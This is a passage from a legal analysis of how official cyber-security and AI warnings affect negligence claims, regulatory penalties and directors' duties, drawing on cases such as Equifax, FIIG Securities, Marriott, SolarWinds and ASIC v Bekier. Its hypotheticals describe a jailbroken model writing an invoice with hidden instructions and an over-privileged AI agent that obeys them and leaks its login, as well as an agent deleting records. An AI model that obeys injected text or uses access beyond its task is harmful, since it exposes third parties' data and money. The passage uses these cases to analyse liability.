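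If courts follow the Restatement, an official warning helps because it shows that the crime was foreseeable. Goldberg and Zipursky reply that American courts do not treat enabling a crime as ordinary negligence. They cite *Port Authority v. Arcadian* (1999), in which a federal appeal court dismissed a claim against a fertiliser manufacturer after terrorists bombed the claimant's buildings. They argue that, under the Restatement's approach, a manufacturer that knew terrorists could turn its product into a bomb might have to pay every victim. They accept that courts sometimes make people pay for a stranger's crime, but only on limited grounds. If they are right about the cases, a warning that criminals are misusing AI models does not by itself make a developer responsible for what those criminals do.

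### One attack and three defendants

Suppose a bookkeeping company uses an AI agent to process invoices for an American hotel chain. The agent also has a login for the chain's reservation system, though it does not need one. In September 2026 a criminal gets around the safeguards on a developer's frontier model and uses it to write an invoice containing hidden instructions. The agent obeys them and sends the criminal its login. The chain requires a second code when employees log in but not when agents do, so the criminal gets in and copies guests' card details. A guest loses $900 that her bank refuses to refund, and she sues the developer, the bookkeeping company and the hotel chain.

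Her claim against the developer is weakest on duty. She is a stranger to the developer and has lost only money. If the court followed the Restatement, she could use the official warnings to show that the developer should have foreseen this sort of crime, but the warnings would not overcome the economic loss rule. She would also have trouble proving causation. Hiding a few lines of text in an invoice does not require a frontier model, and the criminal might have used another developer's model or written the text himself.

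Causation is easy to show against the bookkeeping company, which deployed the agent. An agent without that login could not have given it away, and the Five Eyes agencies had advised in May against giving agents broad access. The criminal's involvement is a weak defence, because the risk of such a crime was a reason to limit the agent's access. Duty is again the weak point, because the company worked for the hotel chain and had no dealings with the guests. The chain could sue under its contract with the bookkeeper, but that contract may cap what it can recover.

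The hotel chain collected the guest's card details, so it is the defendant most likely to owe her a duty, at least in states whose courts reason as Pennsylvania's did. Theft is also the main reason to protect such data. In those states, her difficulty is causation. Even if the chain had emailed the agent a second code, the agent might have passed that on too. She must also show that the fraudulent charges came from this theft and not an earlier one at another company. In a state that applies the economic loss rule strictly, she may lose before the court reaches these questions.

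If the criminal had used the login to disable a hotel's fire alarms and the guest had been burned, the economic loss rule would no longer apply, and the warnings would count for more against each defendant.

### When reasonable care cannot remove the risk

A hotel chain could follow all the official advice and still lose its guests' data. The Five Eyes agencies themselves said breaches will occur. If the chain took reasonable care, its guests get nothing under negligence law, however much they lost. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if careful use of AI agents cannot eliminate the danger to third parties.

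Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, argues that advanced AI should be subject to strict liability instead of the reasonable care standard. American law already applies strict liability to some very dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite, so the people who carry them out must pay for the harm they cause even if they were careful. Porcaro might also make the company that hosts a model and the one that uses it jointly responsible. Under strict liability, judges and juries would not have to work through the latest research to decide what reasonable care required, and AI companies would have a financial reason to develop better safeguards.

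Porcaro's main example, the OpenAI incident of July 2026, involved at least four breaches, but it is not a good example of a risk that care cannot remove. By Porcaro's own account, OpenAI tested an advanced model with few safeguards and did not realise for nearly a week that it was responsible. A claimant could make an ordinary negligence case from those facts. Porcaro's argument is more persuasive for a developer that had used every known safeguard and closely monitored its agent.

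Ramakrishnan defends negligence law, with reservations. A developer receives only part of the benefit that its model brings to society, so if it had to pay for all the harm, it might withhold useful abilities. A model that finds software flaws, for example, helps both criminals and the firms that need to fix those flaws. Negligence law can take those benefits into account. It also covers careless security that lets thieves steal a model, and harm from a model that the developer uses only internally, which product liability law may not.

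Ramakrishnan accepts that proving carelessness can be expensive, and suggests that when a model has plainly malfunctioned, juries should be allowed to infer negligence from the malfunction alone. That would help people who cannot afford to investigate a developer's methods. Porcaro's proposal is better for victims of a developer that could show it had been careful, because the inference would not help them. But Porcaro concedes that courts have traditionally reserved the stricter rule for activities that threaten physical injury or property damage. Courts would have to extend that rule to help a hotel guest who has lost $900.

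## What courts did with cyber security warnings

The hotel guest's claim resembles the lawsuits that Americans have brought for years over stolen personal data. Few of those lawsuits reach trial. Most of the published rulings decide a motion to dismiss, in which the defendant argues that the complaint does not describe a valid claim. The judge assumes that the alleged facts are true when deciding the motion. If the claimant defeats the motion, her argument about a warning is good enough for the case to continue, but it may still fail to persuade a jury.

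### Equifax and a warning about one flaw

Equifax is one of three national credit reporting agencies in the United States. In 2019, Judge Thomas Thrash of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia summarised a complaint against it by 96 consumers in *In re Equifax, Inc., Customer Data Security Breach Litigation*. According to the complaint, a serious flaw came to light on 6 March 2017 in Apache Struts, free software that Equifax used to run the website where consumers disputed their credit records. The next day the Apache Software Foundation released a free patch and urged all users to install it immediately. The Department of Homeland Security also issued warnings about the flaw. Equifax circulated the department's warning among its staff but never installed the patch.

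Congressional investigators later found that Equifax's security team had emailed the alert to more than 400 people and told them to patch within 48 hours. But the mailing list was out of date, so the email missed the staff who would have installed the patch.

Hackers entered through the flaw on 13 May, 67 days after the patch came out, and went unnoticed until the end of July. They stole the personal data of nearly 150 million Americans, including about 145 million Social Security numbers. Equifax told the public on 7 September.

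The warning was about as strong as evidence of notice gets. It came from the government, named the software and reached the company before the harm occurred, and the remedy was free. But in his ruling of 28 January 2019, Judge Thrash mentioned the warning only in his account of the facts and did not rely on it when he discussed negligence.

The judge was answering other objections. Equifax argued that the hackers, not the company, had caused the harm. In Georgia that defence fails if the defendant had reasonable grounds to expect such a crime. The judge found those grounds in the company's general experience. Equifax had watched large breaches at Target, Anthem and its competitor Experian, had suffered several of its own, and had ignored cyber security experts who called its systems dangerously deficient. He based Equifax's duty of care on similar allegations that it knew of a foreseeable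 risk and did not take reasonable measures. Without such a duty, he wrote, businesses that profit from personal data would have an incentive to "turn a blind eye".

The dispute was about whether Equifax should have expected hackers at all, so none of this required an alert about Apache Struts. The alert would have mattered at a trial, where the consumers would have had to prove that a reasonable company would have installed the patch by 13 May. Equifax could have replied that it had a procedure and that an email had gone astray. But its own 48-hour deadline would have shown that its experts thought the patch was urgent, and a reasonable company checks whether anyone has followed such an instruction.

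The ruling does help with the problem the hotel guest faced of proving that the fraud came from this theft and not another. Equifax pointed out that more than 1,500 data breaches had occurred in 2017. Judge Thrash would not let it escape liability just because so many other companies had lost data, and he left it to a jury to decide which breach had caused the fraud. Banks sued too, but he allowed only those that had issued the stolen cards to continue, because the others could not point to a concrete loss of their own.

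He also allowed a claim of negligence per se under section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair business practices. In such a claim, if a court reads a broad statute as requiring reasonable security, the claimant can use official guidance to show what reasonable security is.

The duty of care turned out to be the weakest part of the ruling. Judge Thrash relied on an older Georgia case that recognised a duty "to all the world" not to create unreasonable risks. Equifax asked him to wait because the Georgia Supreme Court was about to consider the point in a case against the state's labour department, where an employee had accidentally emailed a spreadsheet of thousands of people's Social Security numbers to about 1,000 recipients. The judge refused because he thought the court was very unlikely to free a national credit agency of any obligation to protect consumers' data.

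Four months later the court rejected the duty to all the world but left open whether a duty might come from some other source. Alston & Bird's *Georgia Supreme Court Clarifies There Is No Duty to Safeguard Personal Information* (2019) read the decision more broadly. Even on the narrower reading, consumers who filed the Equifax complaint that summer would have had to find a new basis for it, and a government warning, however well documented, would not have supplied one.

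In July 2019, Equifax agreed to pay at least $575 million, and possibly up to $700 million, to settle claims by federal regulators, the states and consumers. The consumers' class action therefore ended without a finding on whether ignoring the alert was negligent. The size of the payment is poor evidence of how much the alert helped the consumers' case, since a company that has lost half the population's data has many other reasons to settle.

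### General warnings in later cases

Carlos Ramirez had worked for a restaurant company that Paradies, a chain of airport shops, later bought. In October 2020, criminals attacked Paradies with ransomware and took the Social Security numbers of current and former employees. A few months later, two states told Ramirez that someone had claimed unemployment benefits in his name. His complaint cited general security recommendations from the US government and Microsoft, rather than an alert about a particular flaw, as examples of what Paradies should have done.

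The trial judge dismissed his negligence claim because he had not alleged that Paradies knew of public announcements about data breaches or had any particular reason to be aware of them. If that approach had survived, every claimant in Georgia would have had to find general warnings that the defendant had read.

The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit took a different view in *Ramirez v. The Paradies Shops, LLC* (2023). Paradies had over $1 billion in sales, more than 10,000 employees and an unencrypted database of over 76,000 people that was allegedly accessible from the internet. The judges used their "judicial experience and common sense" to infer that such a company could have foreseen a cyber attack. They mentioned Ramirez's allegation that Paradies had neglected industry warnings, but they relied mainly on the company's size and the data it held. They also thought it unfair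 to expect more detail from Ramirez, since victims often know only what is in the company's letter and companies have good reasons to keep their security arrangements secret.

The judges based the duty of care on the relationship between employer and employee, rather than on a duty to all the world. That reasoning supports claims by people who handed over their data to get a job or a service, but it would give less support to the consumers whose data Equifax collects, because they have often had no dealings with the company.

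The government's recommendations played a small part in *Ramirez*, and only at the pleading stage. The judges said that surviving summary judgment, when a claimant must produce evidence, "may prove a tougher challenge". A general warning might be more useful at that stage, because a lawyer could ask the company's security staff under oath whether they had read it and what they had changed.

Later Georgia cases have followed the same pattern. Days after *Ramirez*, the same appeal court said that victims of another breach should be allowed to rewrite their negligence claim (Orrick, 2023). Georgia's own appeal judges first recognised a duty to protect personal data in October 2025, in *Bland v Urology of Greater Atlanta*. The case concerned a 2021 breach that affected more than 79,000 patients and employees of a medical practice (Bloomberg Law, *Atlanta Urology Practice Data Breach Suit Gets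 Revived on Appeal*, 2025).

According to CLM, the patients alleged that medical identity theft was a growing crime, that the practice knew of the risk and that proper security would have prevented the breach. These allegations were enough at the pleading stage. But as Chambers' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026* (2026) points out, the decision does not specify which security measures would satisfy the duty. For example, it does not establish whether a medical practice must patch its software within 10 days or 30.

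A claimant also needs an injury that the court recognises. *Only Employees’ Negligence Claim Over Cyberattack Remains After Dismissal* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that a federal judge in Georgia let three workers continue with a negligence claim over a 2023 breach because they had alleged a concrete injury. In April 2026 another judge in the same state dismissed a customer's claim against Bitcoin Depot, which runs cryptocurrency cash machines. *Georgia Federal Court Holds That To Establish Article III Standing To Sue* (Maatman, Bjork and Garippo, 2026) explains that the customer had alleged a risk of identity theft but had not properly described an injury of their own. More evidence that the company had ignored warnings would not have shown such an injury.

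The lawsuits over the Accellion and MOVEit file-transfer software also differ from *Equifax* because criminals started using a flaw before the maker had released a patch, so the organisations that used the software could not have installed one in time. When no patch was available, a claimant has to rely on broader criticisms, such as that the maker should have tested its product better or that a user kept sensitive files on it for too long. General warnings can support those criticisms, but the defendant can fairly say that no official had told it about the flaw the criminals used. The courts' rulings of 2024 and 2025 in these lawsuits were again on the pleadings.

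### Regulators and fair notice

The court gave an official document more weight in *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015). Hackers broke into the Wyndham hotel group's computers three times in 2008 and 2009 and stole customers' card details. The Federal Trade Commission, the main American consumer protection agency, sued under section 5. Wyndham objected that nobody had told it what level of security the law required.

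The Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit held that Wyndham had fair notice. Section 5 requires weighing costs and benefits, much like the Hand formula, and a company can be expected to understand that. The judges also pointed to a guide the commission had published for businesses in 2007, which recommended measures such as firewalls and strong passwords. Although the guide did not declare any of them compulsory, it could have helped Wyndham see that its own practices might fall short. The judges thought that possibility should have been very clear to the company after the second break-in.

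The guide was one of several reasons for the decision, and the court ruled on the pleadings. Wyndham settled later that year. The case is still good authority for a limited use of non-binding advice. A company that ignored published guidance will struggle to argue that it could not have known what was expected. However, fair notice is a defence against the government, and a court that rejects it must still decide whether the company's security was unreasonable.

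Judge Thrash's Equifax ruling cited *Wyndham* to support the point that poor data security can violate section 5. He also discussed a 2018 case in which the Eleventh Circuit cancelled the commission's order against LabMD, a medical laboratory, because the order to run a reasonable security programme was too vague to enforce. A regulator may therefore be able to rely on general guidance to show that a company had notice, but still need something more exact when it tells the company what to do.

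After researchers found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free component of many programs, the commission warned companies in January 2022 that it intended to use its full legal authority against those that failed to take reasonable steps to protect consumers from this flaw or similar ones. It reminded them what Equifax had paid. The warning was not a ruling, so it did not settle what steps were reasonable, but a company that received it could not later claim to have thought patching was purely a technical matter.

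In Britain the Information Commissioner enforces a statutory duty to protect personal data with measures appropriate to the risk. In March 2025 he fined Advanced, a software supplier to the National Health Service, about £3 million after hackers got in through an account without multi-factor authentication, a second check on top of the password. In October he fined the outsourcing company Capita £14 million over a 2023 attack that exposed the data of 6.6 million people. Capita's systems had raised an alert within minutes, but the company took 58 hours to isolate the infected device. A weakness in its administrator accounts had also been reported at least three times before the attack. Because these internal warnings were about Capita's own computers, the company could less easily dispute their relevance than that of a public notice. Both companies settled with the Commissioner, and neither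 penalty was a finding of negligence.

### FIIG Securities

Australia has the most detailed recent judgment. FIIG Securities, a broker specialising in bonds, controlled about A$3 billion to A$3.7 billion of its clients' assets and held copies of their passports, tax numbers and bank details. According to ASIC's *Concise Statement* (2025), the regulator's summary of its claim, an employee browsing the internet on 19 May 2023 accidentally downloaded malware. By 23 May an attacker controlled a privileged account, one with wide powers over the network, and over the next week copied about 385 gigabytes of data.

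On 2 June the Australian Cyber Security Centre, part of the Australian Signals Directorate, told FIIG that someone might have compromised its systems. FIIG's firewall had been sending email alerts since 23 May, but nobody had acted on them. FIIG did not inspect the employee's laptop and discover the theft until 8 June. Two days later, the attacker published two documents containing clients' details on the dark web. ASIC reports that FIIG notified some 18,000 clients.

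ASIC emphasized that lost week. Its announcement of the lawsuit pointed out that FIIG had not known of the incident before the centre called. In *ASIC sues FIIG Securities over cybersecurity failures*, Mehra quotes the regulator's chair as saying that all companies need to follow the centre's advice. The call was a highly specific warning to one company about its own network. But it was weak evidence of what caused the theft because, according to ASIC itself, the attacker had finished copying the data by about 30 May. A faster reply could at most have limited what happened afterwards.

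Neither the call nor any other official warning appears in the Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v FIIG Securities Limited* (2026). FIIG admitted that it knew of the risk of a cyber attack throughout the period in question, from March 2019 to June 2023, so ASIC did not have to prove what the company should have known.

FIIG also admitted a long list of failings. It had between 9 and 14 IT staff, none with enough time or expertise in security. It kept the passwords for privileged accounts in files on its own network. It installed software to detect intruders on some of its machines but did not check the alerts every day. Staff did not install security patches as soon as practicable, although FIIG's own policy required it.

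Two of the missing patches were for well-known flaws, EternalBlue and BlueKeep. FIIG left EternalBlue unpatched from at least March 2019 to February 2023. Criminals had used that flaw in 2017 to spread the WannaCry ransomware around the world. FIIG left BlueKeep unpatched for just over four years from May 2019, although the US National Security Agency publicly urged people to fix it that June. The court could have relied on such alerts to decide whether FIIG should have known about these flaws, but FIIG's admissions made that unnecessary.

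Justice Derrington ordered FIIG to pay a penalty of A$2.5 million, plus A$500,000 towards ASIC's costs, and to hire an independent expert to review its security. The company and the regulator had jointly proposed these orders. Australian courts accept such agreements if persuaded that the facts are accurate and the penalty is appropriate. The court formally found that FIIG broke the law, but nobody argued against that finding. Capital Brief's *FIIG Securities to pay $2.5m penalty for cyber security failure* calls the penalty the first for cyber security failures under the duties of financial licence holders.

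Bargaining between ASIC and FIIG changed the patching standard. ASIC originally claimed that FIIG should have installed critical and high-importance patches within one month and all others within three. The agreed version allowed 30 days for the first group, 90 days for medium-importance patches and 12 months for the rest. Another firm could cite the agreed deadlines as a sign of what ASIC will accept, but they are much weaker evidence of what a judge would require after hearing experts on both sides.

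The judge compared the penalty with the money FIIG had saved. A penalty has to be large enough that breaking the law is not the cheaper choice. Adequate security would have cost about A$1.2 million over the four years, and the penalty was about twice that, but the judge made this comparison after FIIG had been caught. A firm deciding in 2019 whether to spend the money would have considered how likely it was to be attacked and then penalised. If it thought the chance was below 48%, the expected penalty would have been less than A$1.2 million. The firm would also have had to consider claims by its clients and its own losses, which in FIIG's case included about A$1.5 million in repairs.

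It is harder to tell whether the security was worth its cost under the Hand formula. FIIG's repair bill alone would have justified spending A$1.2 million only if an attack was at least 80% likely and the precautions were certain to stop it. The case for spending therefore rests largely on the harm to clients. The judge thought this harm could be significant, but nobody could put a figure on it, as the clients would have had to try to do in a negligence claim.

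Clients suing FIIG in negligence would also have had trouble proving causation. The parties agreed only that better security would have given FIIG an "increased chance" of detecting the attack and preventing some or all of the theft. An increase from 20% to 40%, for example, would not be enough. ASIC did not have to prove causation, because a financial firm breaches its licence duties by having inadequate systems, whether or not anyone loses money.

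Justice Derrington also said that a successful attack does not necessarily mean that the company failed in its duties, since it would be "all but impossible to prevent every cyber attack". This did not help FIIG, because the legal test was whether its defences were adequate, and it had admitted that they were not. The remark would help a firm that had patched promptly and watched its alerts but still lost data to a skilled attacker.

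The judge took much of the legal test from *ASIC v RI Advice* (2022), the first Australian case of this kind. RI Advice was a financial advice company whose network of advisers had a series of cyber incidents over about six years. That case also ended by agreement. The court declared that the company had broken its licence duties, and the company contributed to ASIC's costs but paid no penalty. The judge in *RI Advice* said that cyber risk cannot be reduced to zero but can be brought down to an acceptable level, and that experts in the field, not the general public, should say what that level is. Under that approach, a general warning from ASIC to the whole industry would carry less weight than a specialist's opinion of one company's network, but the specialist could use the warning to explain why the acceptable level had changed.

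### From software flaws to AI

A technical alert has the same value in court whether a person or an AI model found the flaw. If a cyber agency publishes an alert about the payroll company's software in 2027, with a free patch, and the company does nothing for 67 days, its legal position will be at least as bad as Equifax's. It will probably be worse, because companies were warned in 2026 that attackers were getting faster.

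The harder cases will involve companies that installed patches days or weeks late. Equifax had not installed the patch when it discovered the hackers, and FIIG left its two flaws open for years, so neither case shows how much delay a court would allow. The Australian insurer with the 30-day patching rule could now cite an agreed statement, accepted by a court in February 2026, that set a 30-day limit for the most important patches.

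The customers would answer that the 30-day figure came from a settlement and described adequate security at one broker between 2019 and 2023. ASIC's letter to the industry, which raised the possibility of daily patching, came three months after the judgment. An adviser who read both documents in May would have been unlikely to tell the insurer that the old figure was still safe. The insurer could best reply that ASIC knew about the figure when it wrote the letter and did not replace it. That argument is somewhat persuasive, and stronger than relying on the phrase "not new" alone.

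General warnings that AI is helping hackers will add less to the evidence of foreseeability. After *Ramirez*, a large company with a database of Social Security numbers can hardly persuade a Georgia court at the start of a case that hacking was unforeseeable, even if the claimant cites no official document. A general warning matters more in a case against a small firm, because the judges in *Ramirez* relied partly on Paradies's size and might have inferred less about what a small shop could foresee.

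Judges have little experience of harm caused by a company's own AI agent. They may know from common sense that thieves want Social Security numbers, but not that a sentence in white text can make an agent pay a false invoice. The Five Eyes agencies' guidance on agents could therefore help the accounting firm's client more than the government's security recommendations helped Ramirez, because it could supply the knowledge that the judges in his case were willing to assume.

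Such a client will not have the simplest part of the Equifax consumers' case, which was that Apache had released a patch that closed the flaw and installing it would have cost almost nothing compared with the breach. No patch makes an AI agent immune to hidden instructions, so each company has to decide how far to follow the agencies' advice on access and human approval. The accounting firm could argue that requiring approval for every payment would have made the agent useless. The closest precedents on this point are FIIG's admissions that it used privileged accounts for ordinary work and did not review every quarter whether staff still needed their access. A company that gave an AI agent the same freedom and never reviewed it would be making a similar mistake.

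The financial regulators may be the first to use their 2026 letters in court, because they do not have to prove that anyone lost money or that a precaution would have worked. A bank they sued would have good reasons to settle, as FIIG did. If it settled, it would admit that it knew about the risk, and the judge would not have to decide how much weight to give the letter.

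## When a warning reaches the boardroom

When a bank settles with its regulator, its shareholders bear the loss and may want to recover the money from the directors. If the regulator had written to the board a year earlier, the letter would be obvious evidence to use against them. But directors owe their duties mainly to the company, not to its customers, so the court would ask whether the directors had failed the bank rather than whether the bank took enough care of other people's data. In Australia, directors can be liable to the company for carelessness. In Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, directors rarely have to pay damages unless they acted in bad faith, and a letter that is good evidence of carelessness may not be evidence of bad faith.

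### Bad faith in Delaware

Delaware directors owe a duty of care and a duty of loyalty. Section 102(b)(7) of the state's corporation statute allows a company's charter to free its directors from paying damages for breaches of the duty of care, even for gross negligence. Most large companies have such a clause, but it cannot protect a director who was disloyal or acted in bad faith. Shareholders who want damages after a disaster therefore have to prove something worse than negligence.

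Shareholders who sue directors for ignoring a warning usually rely on the oversight duty, which comes from *Caremark* (1996), a case about a health care company accused of paying doctors for referrals. Chancellor Allen held that directors must try in good faith to have a system for learning whether the company is obeying the law. He called this "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court treated oversight as part of the duty of loyalty and held that directors breach it only if they know they are not doing their job. They can breach it by setting up no reporting system, or by setting one up and consciously ignoring what they learn from it. Lawyers call the signs of serious trouble that directors must not ignore "red flags".

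*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) encouraged shareholders to bring more of these claims. Listeria in Blue Bell's ice cream had killed three people. Managers had received warnings about food safety, but the board had no system for hearing about them. The Delaware Supreme Court let the suit continue because food safety was "mission critical" for an ice cream maker.

Even so, few suits get that far. A claim against directors belongs to the company, so the board normally decides whether to bring it. Shareholders can take it over if they set out specific facts showing that at least half of the directors face a substantial likelihood of liability. They must do this before anyone testifies. They get many of their facts from board papers, which Delaware law lets them inspect.

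### Marriott and SolarWinds

Marriott bought the Starwood hotel group for $13 billion in September 2016. Hackers had been inside Starwood's reservation database since July 2014, and neither company had noticed. Marriott's directors already ranked cyber security as the company's biggest risk. In February 2017 its chief information officer told them that Starwood had not required its hotels to follow the card industry's security rules, and that work on one of the main gaps would begin immediately. The full board received its next update a year later. In November 2018, Marriott announced that the breach had exposed the personal information of up to 500 million guests.

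A pension fund that owned Marriott shares obtained about 3,000 pages of company documents and then sued the directors on the company's behalf. Vice Chancellor Will dismissed the suit in *Firemen's Retirement System of St. Louis v. Sorenson* (2021). She wrote that regulators were issuing more guidance on cybersecurity and that boards would have to do more in response, but that this did not make bad faith easier to prove. The card industry's rules were contract terms imposed by card companies, not law. The fund also argued that the directors must have known Marriott was falling short of the Federal Trade Commission's expectations. Will answered that the fund had alleged no facts showing that the directors knew the commission's requirements or knew that Marriott was violating them.

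In *Wyndham*, by contrast, the commission's guide helped show that a hotel company had fair notice of the law. A company has notice of guidance that a reasonable company would have read, but Marriott's directors could be liable only for what they consciously ignored. Britain's Information Commissioner fined Marriott £18.4 million for breaching data protection law, but the fund had no specific facts suggesting that the directors knowingly allowed the violation.

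The February 2017 presentation did not count as an ignored red flag either, because the directors heard about the problem and the plan to fix it at the same meeting. Will thought the plan was, with hindsight, "probably too slow", but the fund had not alleged that the directors had reason to suspect their managers of delay.

The SolarWinds directors had done less than Marriott's. SolarWinds sold software that gave it access to its customers' networks, and Russian hackers hid malicious code in its updates. The attack, discovered in December 2020, affected up to 18,000 customers, and the company's shares lost almost 40% of their value. For a time, the company had used the password "solarwinds123". In the 26 months between its stock market listing and the attack, the full board never discussed cyber security. One board committee received a briefing on it in February 2019 and planned another,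 which never took place.

In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle* (2022), the shareholders' complaint relied partly on official warnings, citing reports by government agencies, a cyber security guide from the New York Stock Exchange, and 2018 guidance from the Securities and Exchange Commission. Vice Chancellor Glasscock considered the commission's guidance their strongest fact, but it covered what public companies had to disclose, not how to manage cyber risk. The exchange's guide wasn't binding. The shareholders had therefore not shown that the directors let the company break the law.

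The judge wrote in a footnote that ignoring warnings to the whole industry was presumably "bad practice", but that it was not enough to show a bad faith failure to oversee SolarWinds in particular. The password was a much more specific danger, and an outsider had told the company's IT staff about it in November 2019. But the shareholders had not alleged that anyone told the board, and the directors could not have ignored in bad faith something they did not know. The judge also found that the two committees amounted to a reporting system, though a "subpar" one. He dismissed the suit, and the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the decision in 2023.

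### Whether an AI warning is a red flag

A general warning about frontier AI is not a red flag by itself if a court follows *Bingle*. But that part of *Bingle* is a footnote, which is weak authority, and a letter addressed to a board and recorded in its minutes is better evidence of knowledge than the reports in the SolarWinds complaint. Even so, the letter proves only that the directors knew of a danger to companies in general. If the American payroll company with the monthly patching routine were incorporated in Delaware, the agency's warning could help the people whose bank details the company lost win their negligence claim, but do almost nothing for shareholders suing the directors over the same theft.

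The letter would be more dangerous to the directors if it were combined with a report from inside the company. Suppose New York's cyber security regulation applies to the payroll company. After the New York financial regulator's letters of May 2026, the security chief writes to the board that the company's risk assessment is out of date and therefore breaches the regulation. The directors now know of a breach of binding law at their own company, but they move on to the next item without acting. If they had instead approved a plan to update the assessment by December, *Sorenson* suggests that they would probably be safe from liability even if thieves broke in before then.

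A warning could also support the argument that the board had no reporting system, since directors who had read the letter could hardly say they were unaware of the subject. But one briefing in 26 months was enough to defeat that claim in *Bingle*, so the argument would work only against a very passive board.

Delaware judges have also doubted whether the oversight duty covers ordinary business risks, as opposed to the risk of breaking the law. Glasscock left that question open, along with whether directors are closely enough connected to a crime an outsider commits against their company to be liable for it. The second doubt is weaker when the company's own AI agent does the damage. If the agent deletes records that a statute requires the company to keep, the company itself has broken the law, as Blue Bell was accused of doing. The shareholders would still have to show that the directors knew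 it was happening or had made no real effort to find out.

### Reasonable care in Australia

Section 180 of Australia's Corporations Act requires directors and other officers to use the care and diligence that a reasonable person would use in their position and in their company's circumstances. They can breach this duty without acting in bad faith, and a company cannot waive it in its constitution. ASIC can ask a court to fine a director who breaches the section and ban them from managing companies.

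The New Zealand Institute of Directors explains in *Directors duties and escalating risk lessons from ASIC v Bekier* that a court decides whether a director was careless by weighing the foreseeable risk of harm to the company against the benefits the company could reasonably expect. This resembles the Hand formula, but it counts only harm to the company, which can change the result. If an Australian company had the payroll company's figures, $400,000 a year of faster patching would remove a 6% chance of a $10 million loss to the victims. The company is negligent towards them if it does not pay for the patching. But if it would have to compensate them for only half of their losses, its expected saving is $300,000, and the directors can argue that they were right not to spend the money. If the company would also lose $2 million to repairs, fines and lost customers, its expected saving rises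 to $420,000, which just justifies the cost.

A warning that AI has made attacks more likely raises both sets of figures. A regulator's letter may raise the company's own figures further, because it makes a fine more likely if the company does nothing. But the directors cannot treat a fine as just another cost, because the courts include any potential breach of the law among the company's circumstances.

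In *ASIC v Healey* (2011), the directors of the Centro shopping centre group had approved accounts that classified more than A$1.5 billion of short-term debt as long-term. Justice Middleton found that they should have noticed the error, because they knew about the debts or should have known about them. He explained that the law expects directors to understand the information they are given and apply "an enquiring mind" to it, but does not expect "infinite knowledge or ability" (quoted in Bell, 2026, *Corporate responsibility and directors' duties in the era of Artificial Intelligence*). A director who receives ASIC's letter on AI and cyber security should probably ask whether the company is patching its software fast enough, but does not need to know how a firewall works.

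A central question in *ASIC v Bekier* (2026), a case about the casino company Star Entertainment, was how far the director may trust the answer. Star's largest junket, a business that brings in wealthy gamblers, was Suncity, a group with reported criminal links. ASIC's *Federal Court finds two Star Entertainment senior executives breached duties* (2026) reports Justice Lee's finding that the chief executive, Matthias Bekier, breached section 180 by mishandling a report by the accounting firm KPMG on weaknesses in Star's money laundering controls. He had also failed to manage the risks of Suncity's private gaming room, even after learning of media allegations about Suncity and a rival casino company, Crown. Paula Martin, the chief legal and risk officer, was liable partly because she did not properly inform the board. The judge dismissed the case against all seven non-executive directors.

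Lee said that directors can rely on their managers without checking, unless they know, or should know, of facts that make the reliance unreasonable. They must ask questions if something has made them suspicious, or would have made a prudent director suspicious. They also cannot substitute management's advice for their own attention to an important matter that is the board's responsibility. The law firm Ashurst points out that a court must judge directors on what they knew or should have known at the time, not on what an investigation later uncovers.

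The media allegations show that a published warning from outside a company can count against an individual officer. But they named Star's own largest junket customer, so they were more like a technical alert about software the company runs than a letter telling a whole industry to be careful. A general AI letter gives a non-executive director no reason to distrust the company's managers, so on its own it probably would not remove the director's right to rely on them. It does give the director a reason to ask a question, and the answer may be more damaging than the letter. If the security chief replies that 300 urgent patches are more than two months overdue, the board has a warning much closer to the KPMG report.

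### A letter in the board papers

Suppose the company secretary of the Australian insurer with the 30-day patching rule did as ASIC had asked and put the letter of 8 May in the papers for a board meeting on 10 June. The email with the papers would show when each director received the letter, and the minutes would show who was in the room when it came up. After the theft of customers' medical records in July, ASIC would hardly need to argue about what the directors should have known, because it could prove what they had in front of them about four weeks earlier.

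The minutes also affect the directors' best defence. Under the business judgment rule in section 180(2), directors meet the standard of care if they make a decision in good faith and for a proper purpose, have no personal interest in it, inform themselves as far as they reasonably believe appropriate, and rationally believe that it is in the company's best interests. A belief can be rational even if the reasoning behind it is unconvincing. But the rule applies only if the directors made a decision. In a passage that Bell quotes from *ASIC v Rich* (2009), Justice Austin said that a director who "simply neglected to deal with proper safeguards" has not made a business judgment. Directors currently bear the burden of proving these conditions.

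If the insurer's minutes record only that "the board noted ASIC's letter", they prove that the directors knew of the letter but not that the directors decided anything. Without a decision, the directors could not use the business judgment defence, which might have ended the case. They would not automatically be liable, because ASIC would still have to show that reasonable directors would have asked about patching, and the directors could still argue that they trusted competent managers.

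Suppose instead that the directors asked about the 30-day rule, and the security chief told them that faster patching might crash the claims system. They decided to keep the rule until September while staff tested a faster one. That is a business judgment, and it would probably protect the directors even if a judge would have chosen differently, but it would not protect the insurer. Customers suing the insurer for negligence could use the same minutes that help the directors to prove that the insurer knew attackers were getting faster and chose to wait. They could not win on that alone, because the insurer might have had good reasons to wait.

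If the company secretary never tabled the letter, the non-executive directors might reasonably say that nobody had told them about it, though it was public and ASIC had addressed it to directors as well as firms. The executive who kept it from them would be at greater legal risk, because Martin's case shows that failing to inform the board can itself be a breach. The penalties in that case were heavy. *ASIC v Bekier* (Halstead, Brolsma and colleagues, 2026) reports that Justice Lee fined the former chief executive A$700,000 and banned him for six years, and fined Martin A$400,000 and banned her for seven.

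Directors' use of AI also leaves records. Bell expects it to produce "a new avalanche of discovery", the process in which each side has to hand over relevant documents. If one of the insurer's directors had asked a chatbot whether ASIC's letter mattered, both the question and the answer might be used as evidence. In a Delaware case, the chief executive of the games company Krafton had followed ChatGPT's advice on how to avoid paying up to $250 million under a contract. He deleted the chats, but the other side still used ChatGPT's output against him at trial.

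A director who relies on such an answer may also lose some protection. Section 189 of the Act presumes that a director's reliance on certain employees and experts is reasonable, but only if the director has first assessed their advice independently. Bell points out that an expert must be a person under this section, and that advice is hard to assess independently when nobody can see how the AI system reached it. A director who read only a chatbot's summary of ASIC's letter would therefore be in a weaker position than one who asked the security chief to explain the letter.

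### What the Chief Justice said, and what law firms made of it

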